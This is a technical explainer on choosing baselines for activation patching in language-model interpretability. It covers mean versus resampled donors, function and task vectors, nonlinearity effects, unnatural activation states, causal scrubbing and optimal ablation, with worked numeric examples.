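*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits across six tasks and five models and found that zeroing the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as zeroing another task's circuit did. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation didn't change the conclusions. These results don't contradict the LessWrong post. A claim about one head can depend entirely on that head's offset, whereas a comparison between whole circuits may hold under either baseline because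 both circuits are ablated with the same kind.

### Which prompts to average

#### Clean, corrupted or both

ABC prompts are a good source of baseline activations for the IOI task because they contain no repeated name. Suppose a head's output contains a 1 whenever a name has appeared before and a 0 otherwise. The mean over clean IOI prompts is 1, so patching it into another clean prompt changes nothing and the head seems irrelevant. The mean over ABC prompts is 0, so patching it in removes the signal. The mean over equal numbers of both is 0.5, which removes only half the signal and would probably understate the head's effect.

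Clean donors still remove some information. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where that name first appeared, and that the second has the larger effect. If all the donors follow the BABA pattern, the repeated name always comes first, so the mean preserves the second signal. If half of them follow ABBA, that signal varies and the mean blurs it, even though every donor is clean. The mix of patterns in the donors can therefore matter as much as whether they are clean or corrupted. (Averaged clean activations can also serve to restore a behaviour in a corrupted run, which is a separate use.)

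#### Prompts the model gets wrong

Researchers who average clean activations must also decide whether to keep the prompts that the model answers incorrectly. This choice hardly matters for IOI in GPT-2 small, because the model is almost always right, but it could matter on a harder task. For example, if the model is right on 60% of the donor prompts, and a head's signal is 1 on those and 0 on the rest, the mean signal is 0.6 over all donor prompts and 1 over the correct ones.

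The filtered mean is better for restoring a behaviour because it represents the model when the mechanism works. But filtering favours easier donor prompts, so the result may not apply to the task as a whole. ABC donors can't be filtered this way because an ABC prompt has no single right answer.

#### The receiving prompt in its own average

If the donors and receiving prompts come from the same dataset, each receiving prompt may be one of its own donors. Leaving out the subscripts for component and position, the baseline is then

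$$\bar{M} = \frac{1}{m} M(x) + \frac{m-1}{m} \bar{M}_{-x}$$

where $\bar{M}_{-x}$ is the mean over the other donors. The patch leaves 1/*m* of the original activation in place. With 100 donors that is 1% and probably harmless, but with seven it is 14%, enough to make a component look less important than it is.

The correction needs no extra runs of the model:

$$\bar{M}_{-x} = \frac{m\bar{M} - M(x)}{m-1}$$

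Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts and patched into IOI prompts, so they didn't have to exclude the receiving prompt from the mean. Even with separate datasets, a milder problem can occur when a donor shares a name with the receiving prompt. If one of seven ABC donors happens to have "Mary" in the same slot, a seventh of the mean still comes from "Mary".

### What the tools compute

AutoCircuit, the library that Miller and colleagues released with their study, offers five kinds of mean, along with zeros and single-prompt baselines. Its guide, *3) Other Features*, describes the means only as calculated over a batch or over a whole prompt dataset. The names of the options are more specific:

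| Option | Donors | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| BATCH_TOKENWISE_MEAN | The current batch | Separate |
| BATCH_ALL_TOK_MEAN | The current batch | Pooled |
| TOKENWISE_MEAN_CLEAN | All clean prompts | Separate |
| TOKENWISE_MEAN_CORRUPT | All corrupted prompts | Separate |
| TOKENWISE_MEAN_CLEAN_AND_CORRUPT | All prompts of both kinds | Separate |

For the two batch options, the researcher also specifies whether to use the clean or the corrupted prompts in the batch. Both options make the baseline depend on the batch size, which researchers usually choose for speed. With a batch size of 16, the baseline for each receiving prompt is a mean over 16 donor prompts, and changing the batch size or shuffling the data changes that mean.

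The source code in auto_circuit's *Ablation activations* follows the four steps given earlier. For a dataset mean, it runs the model on every batch, collects the activations, divides by the number of batches (or twice that number if it uses both clean and corrupted prompts), and writes the result into every batch. This mean of batch means is correct only because the library's batches are all the same size. In custom code, the last batch is often smaller. If 16 prompts average 2 and a final batch of 4 prompts averages 7, the mean of the batch means is 4.5, but the true mean over the 20 prompts is 3.

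The code does not group prompts by template. If a researcher loads all 15 IOI templates together and picks TOKENWISE_MEAN_CORRUPT, the code computes a single mean for each position, pooled over the templates. Reproducing the per-template baseline that Wang and colleagues used would require loading each template as a separate dataset. The function that prepares baselines for a whole dataset also takes its donor prompts from the data it patches, so with TOKENWISE_MEAN_CLEAN, each clean prompt that receives a patch is included in its own average. Computing the mean from a second dataset with the library's lower-level function avoids this.

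The EAP-IG library is named after edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced. Méloux and colleagues describe its simplest form as the gradient of the output metric multiplied by the difference between a component's activation and its baseline. With an averaged baseline, the mean is subtracted from the activation, so a badly aligned mean distorts the estimate just as it would distort an actual patch.

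Méloux and colleagues ran the library with three baseline settings: "patching" uses the corrupted prompt, "mean" averages over all positions, and "mean-positional" takes a separate average for each position. They compared the resulting circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on the task of completing a year with a later one. With all other settings the same, "mean" gave a circuit of 28 connections and "mean-positional" one of 33. The two circuits shared only 14 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.30.

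## Averaged clean activations inserted into corrupted prompts

Activations averaged over clean prompts can also restore a behaviour when a researcher inserts them into a corrupted run. The best-known example involves in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never names the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used averaged clean activations to find the attention heads that carry information about the task.

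### Building a function vector

For GPT-J, the 2021 model from the noise experiments, the procedure has six steps:

1. For each task, collect 100 clean prompts, each with ten examples and a new query. Keep only prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first.
2. Record every head's output at the last token of each prompt and average it over the 100 prompts.
3. Build 25 corrupted prompts for the task by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" may be paired with "small" and "big" with "cold".
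4. Run the model on each corrupted prompt, overwrite one head's output at the last token with its mean, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
5. Average this gain over all corrupted prompts and all 18 tasks, and rank the heads by it.
6. For each task, add up the means of the ten highest-ranked heads. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The gain in step 4 is the effect score given earlier for an averaged baseline, with a shuffled prompt as the receiving prompt and the probability of the right answer as the output metric. If $\bar{M}_e^t$ is the mean of head *e* over the clean prompts for task *t*, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads, the function vector is

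$$v_t = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{M}_e^t$$

The heads are ranked across all tasks together, so every function vector uses the same ten heads, and only the means differ. Patching at the last token also avoids the alignment problem that affects other averaged baselines, because every prompt ends at the same point in its template, however long its examples are.

The search takes a lot of compute because each of GPT-J's 448 heads needs a patched run on each of the 450 corrupted prompts, or 201,600 runs in all. No single head restores the task, since even the best one raised the probability of the right answer by only about 5 percentage points on average. Todd and colleagues settled on ten heads because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at around that number.

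Shuffling the answers doesn't remove all information about the task. In a prompt about countries and capitals, the shuffled answers are still capitals, so a head that only signals "name a capital" may behave much the same in both runs and get a low score. The model can also sometimes infer the task from the wrong pairings, which is probably why GPT-J answered 39.1% of the shuffled prompts correctly without any patch.

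To test the finished vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token. They compared it with a simpler average, the mean of the whole residual stream at one layer over clean prompts. These are GPT-J's accuracies in per cent, averaged over six tasks:

| Intervention | Shuffled labels | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| Averaged layer state added | 79.5 | 9.5 |
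| Function vector added | 90.8 | 57.5 |

The test includes only queries that the model answers correctly after ten clean examples, so 90.8% means that the vector recovered about nine tenths of those correct answers. Including the other queries changed the results little. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, function vectors raised accuracy from 52.3% to 96.5% with shuffled labels and from 8.2% to 83.8% with no examples.

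### Adding a vector instead of overwriting

Step 4 is ordinary patching, since the mean replaces the head's output. The final test isn't, because the function vector goes on top of what is already there:

$$h' = h + v_t$$

Suppose one number in the residual stream at the last token is the sum of a format part, a task part and a query part. On clean prompts, the format part is 6, the task part is 3 and the query part averages 4, so the mean is 13. The receiving prompt has no examples, so its task part is 0. Its format part is 6 and its query part is 5, for a total of 11. With ten clean examples, its total would have been 14.

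| Intervention | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with the mean | 6 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| Add the mean | 11 + 13 | 24 |
| Add only the task part | 11 + 3 | 14 |

Overwriting the activation with the mean supplies the task part but replaces this query's part with an average query's. The model can often compensate, because later heads can still read the query at its own position. Adding the mean to the activation keeps this query's part but doubles the format part and adds the average query part. Adding only the task part gives exactly the right value.

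A real function vector presumably falls somewhere between the last two rows. It includes only the output of ten heads, but that output also contains whatever those heads produce on every prompt. This may be why the function vector did so much better than the averaged layer state when there were no examples.

Some of the usual patching checks don't work when a vector is added to an activation instead of replacing it. For example, researchers can't test their code by inserting a prompt's own activation and confirming that nothing changes, because adding the activation to itself doubles it. They also have to choose how much to scale the added vector.

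Todd and colleagues added the whole vector at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers. One of the ten heads is in layer 24, so its output entered the model much earlier than usual. When they instead added each head's mean at its own layer, accuracy was about the same on most tasks. On prompts with no examples, it was lower for English-to-French translation and higher for past tenses.

### Why an average suits this question

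The clean prompts for a task have different example words and queries but demonstrate the same mapping. If the activation comes from a single clean prompt ending in "Japan →", the last-token state may already contain part of the answer "Tokyo", which doesn't help in a prompt about Italy. Averaging over 100 queries largely cancels out the information about particular answers and keeps the information about the task.

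Averaging also preserves anything else the answers have in common. When Todd and colleagues decoded the country-to-capital vector directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test whether the vector works simply by making capitals more likely, they built substitute vectors that decode to almost the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary. On prompts with no examples, the real capitals vector gave 83.2% accuracy and its substitute 29.0%. For antonyms the gap was much smaller, 48.2% against 39.6%.

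The effect also depends on the query. For South Africa, the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3, so the model was evidently applying the task to the new country. Antonyms support the same conclusion. If the vector *v* worked by shifting a word's encoding *w* to that of its antonym *w′*, then *w* + *v* = *w′* and *w′* + *v* = *w*, which is only possible if *v* = 0.

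Step 1 filters the donors because they need to contain the task signal. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the procedure to two models that take both images and text. Each prompt had four example pictures of a relation such as "above", followed by a query picture. To corrupt a prompt of synthetic images, they gave each of its four examples a different relation, so that the prompt favoured none of them.

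The mean covers all clean prompts for a relation. On the synthetic images, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct answered only 26.8% of prompts correctly after four examples, so most of the averaged activations may have come from runs where it answered incorrectly. The mean vectors still improved accuracy on prompts without examples. A mean can apparently carry a usable signal even when the model is often wrong, but we can't tell how much better a mean over only the correct runs would have been.

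### Task vectors from a single prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got a similar result without averaging. Their prompt contains examples of a task followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →". They record the residual stream at the final arrow after layer *L* and call it the task vector. They run the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and overwrite the arrow's state at layer *L* with the task vector. They choose *L* by trying different layers on separate development data.

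Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor a patch, they reached only 10–20%. The results for GPT-J varied a good deal by task:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
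| French to English | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Upper to lower case | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The dummy query keeps the real query out of the vector, which is also one effect of averaging in Todd and colleagues' method. The vector may still contain traces of "Plum" and of the example words. To see how much these traces matter, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each with different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors from the same task were closer to each other than to those from other tasks. One prompt therefore represented its task reasonably well, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers in models from 2023 or earlier.

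The patch also worked when the examples in the prompt demonstrated a conflicting task. When the examples showed the past tense and the task vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

The gap between these results and the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got from their averaged layer state may not be due to averaging alone. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the state and searched for the best layer, whereas Todd and colleagues added the average to the state. The two studies also used different tasks and templates. Neither compared one donor with many while holding these other factors fixed.

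Later work tends to combine the two methods. According to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), the typical way to collect a task vector is to average the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) used 100 prompts with 60 examples each and patched the resulting vector into a prompt with no examples.

### One function vector per prompt

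*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the IOI study, tested a similar idea for function vectors in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They located the function-vector heads in much the same way as Todd and colleagues, but instead of averaging over prompts, they computed a separate vector for each prompt by summing those heads' outputs at its last token.

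They then isolated each example's contribution by restricting attention so that the last token could only read that example and the query. This gave one partial vector $v_i$ per example, and they fitted the full vector as

$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are the same for every prompt in a batch, so a batch of five-example prompts has only five weights, one for each example position.

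The fitted vectors were still close to the actual ones, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The mean R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875. These figures come from Gemma 2-2B, a 2024 model. The fitted vectors also recovered most of the actual vectors' effect on accuracy when added to prompts with no examples.

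#### What a mean over prompts hides

Averaging over prompts can hide how much each example contributed. Suppose a model gives the two examples in one prompt weights of 0.8 and 0.2 because the first is more informative, and gives those in another prompt 0.2 and 0.8 because the second is more informative (these figures are invented). The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so we would conclude that the model weights all examples equally, even though it gives more weight to the informative example in both prompts.

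Wang, Wang and colleagues found this kind of preference in prompts with ambiguous examples. In a past-tense task, for instance, "put → put" also fits a rule that copies the word. Each prompt had ten examples, and only the third, sixth and ninth made the task clear. With normal attention, the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of the attention that went to examples. Blocking attention between examples reduced that share to 32%, close to the 30% expected from an even spread. The model had used the other examples to identify the informative ones.

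These percentages are averages over 100 prompts. They show the preference because the clear examples were in the same three positions in every prompt. If those positions had varied at random, averaging the attention by position would have hidden the preference. Averaging hides less on ordinary tasks, where attention depends mostly on position and later examples get more.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used patching to trace the preference to the examples' keys, the vectors that are compared with a head's query vector to determine where the head attends. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear examples in other prompts for the same task, the preference disappeared and attention again depended largely on position. An averaged function vector would not help much here, because it is a sum of head outputs and does not show which examples the heads attended to.

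### When the input format changes

Todd and colleagues collected their vectors from prompts in a single question-and-answer template, then tested them in 20 others with different labels and separators. In GPT-J, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels and from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts with no examples. These gains are smaller and more variable than in the original template, but they suggest that a vector from one template can convey the task in another.

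Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tried larger changes of format. They took seven concepts, such as antonyms and past tenses, and presented each as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, and ran them on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models from 2024.

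Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors for all seven concepts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Much of a vector's direction therefore reflects the format of the prompts. Averaging over more prompts in the same format won't remove the format's effect, because all of those prompts share it.

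Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent the concept in the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on all pairs of prompts and ranked the heads by how well the similarity of the outputs matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models, none of the five highest-ranked heads were among the five that patching ranked highest.

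They then added both kinds of vector, averaged over the 50 prompts for each concept and format, to prompts with mixed signals. One such prompt has three antonym examples, then two English-to-French translations, then "salty →". Without an added vector, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigns a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for "salty", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows, in percentage points, which words gained the most probability from the antonym vectors.

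| Format of the donor prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French donors therefore did lead the model to an antonym, but in French. The one from multiple-choice donors mainly produced the opening bracket that comes before an answer letter. Testing only that vector would have suggested that the heads carried no information about antonyms.

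Concept vectors are more consistent across formats, but they don't replace function vectors as a way to restore a behaviour. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and seem to work only if the prompt already contains the concept.

The heads that patching finds vary less across prompt formats than the vectors do. Opiełka and colleagues found the same function-vector heads as before when they patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts. A researcher may therefore be able to locate the heads using donor prompts in one format, but should recompute the heads' mean activations for each format in which the vector has to work.

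## Why averaging activations is not the same as averaging effects

Averaging activations can give a different result from averaging outputs because of what the model computes after the patch. Let *a* be the activation at the patched location, and let *f* be everything the model computes afterwards, including the output metric. Patching in the averaged activation gives *f*(mean of *a*), while patching in each donor separately and averaging the outputs gives the mean of *f*(*a*). The two are equal if *f* is linear. Otherwise they can differ enough to change whether a component seems to matter.

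### A head that outputs +1 or −1

Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, so its mean is 0. The table compares the two kinds of averaging for three invented versions of *f*.

| Later layers compute | Donor with +1 | Donor with −1 | Mean of *f*(*a*) | *f*(mean of *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*a* + 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| *a*² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* − 0.5 if positive, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

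The two methods agree for the linear function. With *a*², both of the head's real outputs give 1, so patching in another prompt's value changes nothing and the head's effect score is 0. Patching in the mean changes the result from 1 to 0 on every prompt. Later layers therefore depend on the head's output being nonzero, but not on which of its two values it takes. A researcher using single-prompt baselines would conclude that later layers don't use the head, while one using an averaged baseline would conclude that they depend on it.

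The last row resembles a neuron that responds only above a threshold. Half the donors exceed the threshold, but their mean doesn't.

Transformers have several nonlinear steps, including the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the activation functions in the MLPs, and layer normalisation. The metric adds another if it is a probability or a loss instead of a logit difference. A head near the end of the network has fewer of these steps after it, so the two methods should agree more closely for a late head than for an early one.

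### Two ends of one scale

For activations close to their true mean *μ*, we can approximate *f* by a second-order expansion:

$$f(a) \approx f(\mu) + g^\top (a-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top H\,(a-\mu)$$

Here *g* is the slope of *f* at *μ*, and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply *f* curves. Now let the baseline be the mean of *m* independently drawn donors. On average this baseline equals *μ*, so the slope term averages out to zero. The covariance of a single activation is Σ, and that of a mean of *m* activations is Σ/*m*. Averaging the last term therefore gives

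$$\mathbb{E}[f(\bar a_m)] \approx f(\mu) + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{2m}$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number, tr(*H*Σ) is just the second derivative times the variance.

A single-prompt baseline is the case *m* = 1, which includes the whole curvature term. As *m* grows, the term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches *f*(*μ*). The two kinds of baseline are therefore ends of one scale. For the head followed by *a*², *μ* is 0, *H* is 2 and Σ is 1, so the expected output is 1/*m*:

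| Donors in the mean | 1 | 2 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

With the seven or so prompts per template in the IOI study, about a seventh of the curvature term would remain.

The formula gives the expected output over random choices of donors. Any particular donor also shifts the output by $g^\top(a-\mu)$, which may be much larger than the curvature term. Repeating the patch with other donors and averaging the outputs cancels this shift but leaves the curvature term unchanged. So averaging the outputs of more single-donor patches won't bring the result closer to the output from an averaged baseline. For *a*², the average output is 1 however many donors we use.

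The expansion assumes that activations stay close to *μ*, and it fails for the threshold in the first table. The threshold function is flat at the mean, so its slope and curvature are 0 and the formula predicts no gap, but the real donors average 0.25. Replacing one name with another may also be too large a change for the expansion. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the two baselines are related than for estimating the gap in a real model.

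### States the model never produces

In the example, no prompt makes the head output its mean of 0. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a real case like this in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They plotted the distributions of individual numbers in the attention heads' outputs, and one distribution had two peaks, neither at zero. Most had a single peak around zero, so the mean is a typical value.

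An unusual state can also fail to trigger the computation that every real state triggers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small network that we can use to show this. Four numbers feed into three units, each of which outputs 0 if its input is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a_1 + 0.25a_2 + 0.5a_4 - 0.5)$$
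$$u_2 = \max(0,\ a_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means that the input belongs to class A. There are two real class-A states:

| State | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network puts both real states in class A but not their mean. The mean lies halfway between them, so checking that each number stays within its normal range would not reveal a problem.

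Grant and colleagues use this network to study a different intervention, which adds the difference between the two class means to a class-B state. This changes the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which has a score of 0.5. The network now outputs "class A", as intended, but the whole score comes from *u*₃, which is 0 for every real state of either class. They call this a hidden pathway. The experiment looks successful even though the model never uses this computation on real inputs. In other cases, an unusual state is harmless because it differs from real states only in directions that don't affect later layers.

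#### Shorter vectors and layer normalisation

Averaging also shortens vectors. For any activation,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

so the squared length of the mean is less than the average squared length by the total variance. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) on half the prompts and (3, −4) on the rest. Both vectors have length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3.

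This matters because transformers apply layer normalisation to the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. Li and Janson simplify this step to dividing the vector by its length, which is enough here. If (3, 4) and (3, −4) are the whole residual stream, normalising them gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Normalising their mean, (3, 0), gives (1, 0). The first number is 3 in all three vectors before normalisation, but afterwards it is two thirds larger in the mean than in the real states. Patching in the mean therefore removes the part that varies and, after normalisation, amplifies the part that stays the same.

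The effect is smaller if the researcher replaces only one head. Suppose the head's output is (3, ±4, 0), with mean (3, 0, 0), and the rest of the stream adds up to (0, 0, 12). The stream has length 13 with a real output and about 12.4 with the mean, so after layer normalisation the rest of the stream is about 5% larger when the mean is used. In a faithfulness test, the researcher replaces most of the model's heads at once, and these small changes can add up.

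#### Real values in unusual combinations

Single donors can cause this problem too. Grant and colleagues consider a pair of numbers whose real values fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first number from a donor at (*r*, 0) and writing it into a receiving prompt at (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, at 1.41*r* from the centre. They prove that swapping individual coordinates in every possible way eventually produces an unreal state unless the real values fill a box aligned with the axes.

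In this example an averaged baseline would be safer. Replacing the first number with its mean of 0 leaves the receiving prompt at (0, *r*), which is a real state. If the real states formed a ring instead of a filled disc, the mean could put the patched state in the empty middle. Which baseline is safer depends on the shape of the real states, which we usually don't know in a large model.

### Checking for unnatural states in real models

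Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often patches succeed through such hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. Liu and Chen switched them off to find which patches had relied on them.

Distance from real activations was a poor guide to whether a successful patch depended on a planted pathway. On a task with "he" and "she" as the answers, the distance to the nearest real activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out these patches, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Successes that relied on a planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to real activations than genuine successes were.

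They also ran standard patches on the unmodified models. For each successful patch, they forced the later MLP neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer's margin was lost. At most 0.8% of the successes for any type of patch lost more than a typical margin, and none did for full patches from a single matched donor. This is only partly reassuring, because the test caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. Liu and Chen didn't test patches that write in a plain mean.

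A mean could easily fall into this blind spot, since each of its numbers lies within the range of the donors' values. Some existing checks have the same weakness. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' responses, flags a patched activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the activations in normal runs:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

The default threshold is 2. If the donors are the same prompts that supply *μ*, an averaged baseline has a distance of exactly 0, so it can never trigger a warning. The average of *D*² over real activations equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary output of a 64-dimensional head has a distance of about 8. By this formula, the check would flag nearly every real donor. Liu and Chen also found that Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82 across their models, tasks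 and types of pathway.

### The causal scrubbing case for resampling

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of a model's behaviour. The researcher replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, then checks whether the behaviour survives. If, under the explanation, a component doesn't matter, replacing its activation with one from any other input should preserve the behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing* therefore uses resampling instead of zeros or means, and the reasons are in its appendix.

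One reason is that a mean may be a state the model never produces, which can make the patched model perform better or worse than it should. The appendix describes a model that happens to predict higher numbers whenever one module is at its mean, even though that module is irrelevant to the data under study. Suppose patching in the mean adds 1 to every prediction and the right answer is 10. A prediction of 12 becomes 13, which makes the module seem useful, while a prediction of 8 becomes 9, which makes it seem harmful. A random real activation avoids both errors, because training has shaped how the model responds to real activations.

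Another objection in the appendix is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. For example, a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, might normally use modules M1 and M2. If M2 is switched off, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean is 0, patching in the mean is the same as switching M2 off, so M3 takes over, performance hardly drops, and M2 appears irrelevant. Patching in M2's output from another input doesn't trigger M3, so performance drops significantly.

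The better baseline in this example depends on what the researcher wants to know. Both results are correct, since the model can work without M2, as the mean shows, but normally relies on it, as the resampled value shows. Redwood Research wants to explain how the model works, and that explanation has to include M2, so resampling is the better test for its purpose.

Resampling several components at once requires deciding whether they should share a donor. Suppose two heads always output the same value, both +1 or both −1, and later layers multiply them. With a shared donor, the product is always 1. With separate donors, it is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages 0, which is also the product of the two means. Separate donors keep each head's variation but destroy the correlation between the heads. *Causal scrubbing* treats both choices as reasonable experiments that test slightly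 different explanations. By default, it uses one donor for all the unimportant inputs to a given component and another for those of the next component.

### What a single donor adds

The main reply to this case is that a single donor pushes the model towards that donor's answer. Li and Janson describe a classifier with two possible inputs, *x* and *x*′, which relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It assigns all its probability to the first label on *x* and to the second on *x*′. If we could delete the component's information, a sensible model would give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead patch in the component's value from *x*′ while the model runs on *x*, the model assigns all its probability to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. If the model were 99% confident instead of certain, the two losses would be 0.64 and 4.50.

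They call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. In some cases of spoofing, the inserted value makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, which can happen even if every activation looks normal. In others, the inserted value conflicts with other activations and produces an incoherent state. Pochinkov and colleagues make a similar distinction between the information an ablation removes and the noise it adds.

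The metric affects how much spoofing matters. Suppose one donor moves the logit difference to +3.5 and another moves it to −3.5. The average logit difference is 0, which is also what patching in the mean activation would give if later layers were linear. The losses don't cancel when averaged, because a confident wrong answer raises the loss much more than a confident right answer lowers it. For any function that curves upwards, like this loss, the mean of *f*(*a*) is at least as large as *f*(mean of *a*), so resampling will show at least as much damage as patching in the mean.

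We can also treat both baselines as estimates of the average output over all possible donors. One random donor gives the right value on average, but any single result may be far off. Patching in the mean activation over many donors gives a stable result, but the curvature of *f* biases it. Both methods take one patched run per receiving prompt. If each of 500 receiving prompts has its own random donor, the average effect score covers 500 donors without any extra patched runs. But this average still includes the spoofing, so it doesn't measure only the information that the component provides.

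### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a different constant, which they choose by training. For a component set to the value *a*, let *M*(*X*, *a*) be the model's output on prompt *X*, and let *M*(*X*) be its normal output. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original model's. There is no direct formula for *a*\*, so the optimization starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

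The argument rests on defining a component's importance by how well the model could perform a task without any information from that component. Zeros, an overall mean and a randomly drawn donor all delete the same information, because none depends on the receiving prompt. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing, so the constant that does the least damage also includes the least spoofing.

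Random donors can't give a lower expected loss than the constant that minimizes it, because their expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. This guarantee doesn't extend to a matched donor or a mean from the receiving prompt's own template, because both keep some information about that prompt.

In the example with *a*², the best constant is +1 or −1, and the loss is zero. This correctly shows that the head provides no information that later layers use, whereas using the mean made the head look essential. With the linear function 3*a* + 2 and squared error as the loss, the best constant is 0, the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds generally when the later computation is linear in the activation. Optimal ablation therefore extends the mean to nonlinear models. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI,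 optimal ablation caused a third as much loss as mean ablation.

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest a simpler constant, the most common value of each number in a head's output. To find it, they sort the values into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest bin. For a number with two peaks, this picks a value that occurs, unlike the mean. But they choose each value separately, so the values together may form a vector that no prompt produces.

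#### The objection that the constant is fitted

With optimal ablation, the researcher trains the constants that replace activations to keep the loss low, then reports that low loss as evidence about the component or circuit. In a circuit test on GPT-2 small, each head has 64 trainable numbers and each MLP has 768, for a total of more than 18,000 if the researcher replaces them all. Testing on separate prompts guards against fitting the constants to particular prompts, but it doesn't show that the model is using its normal mechanism.

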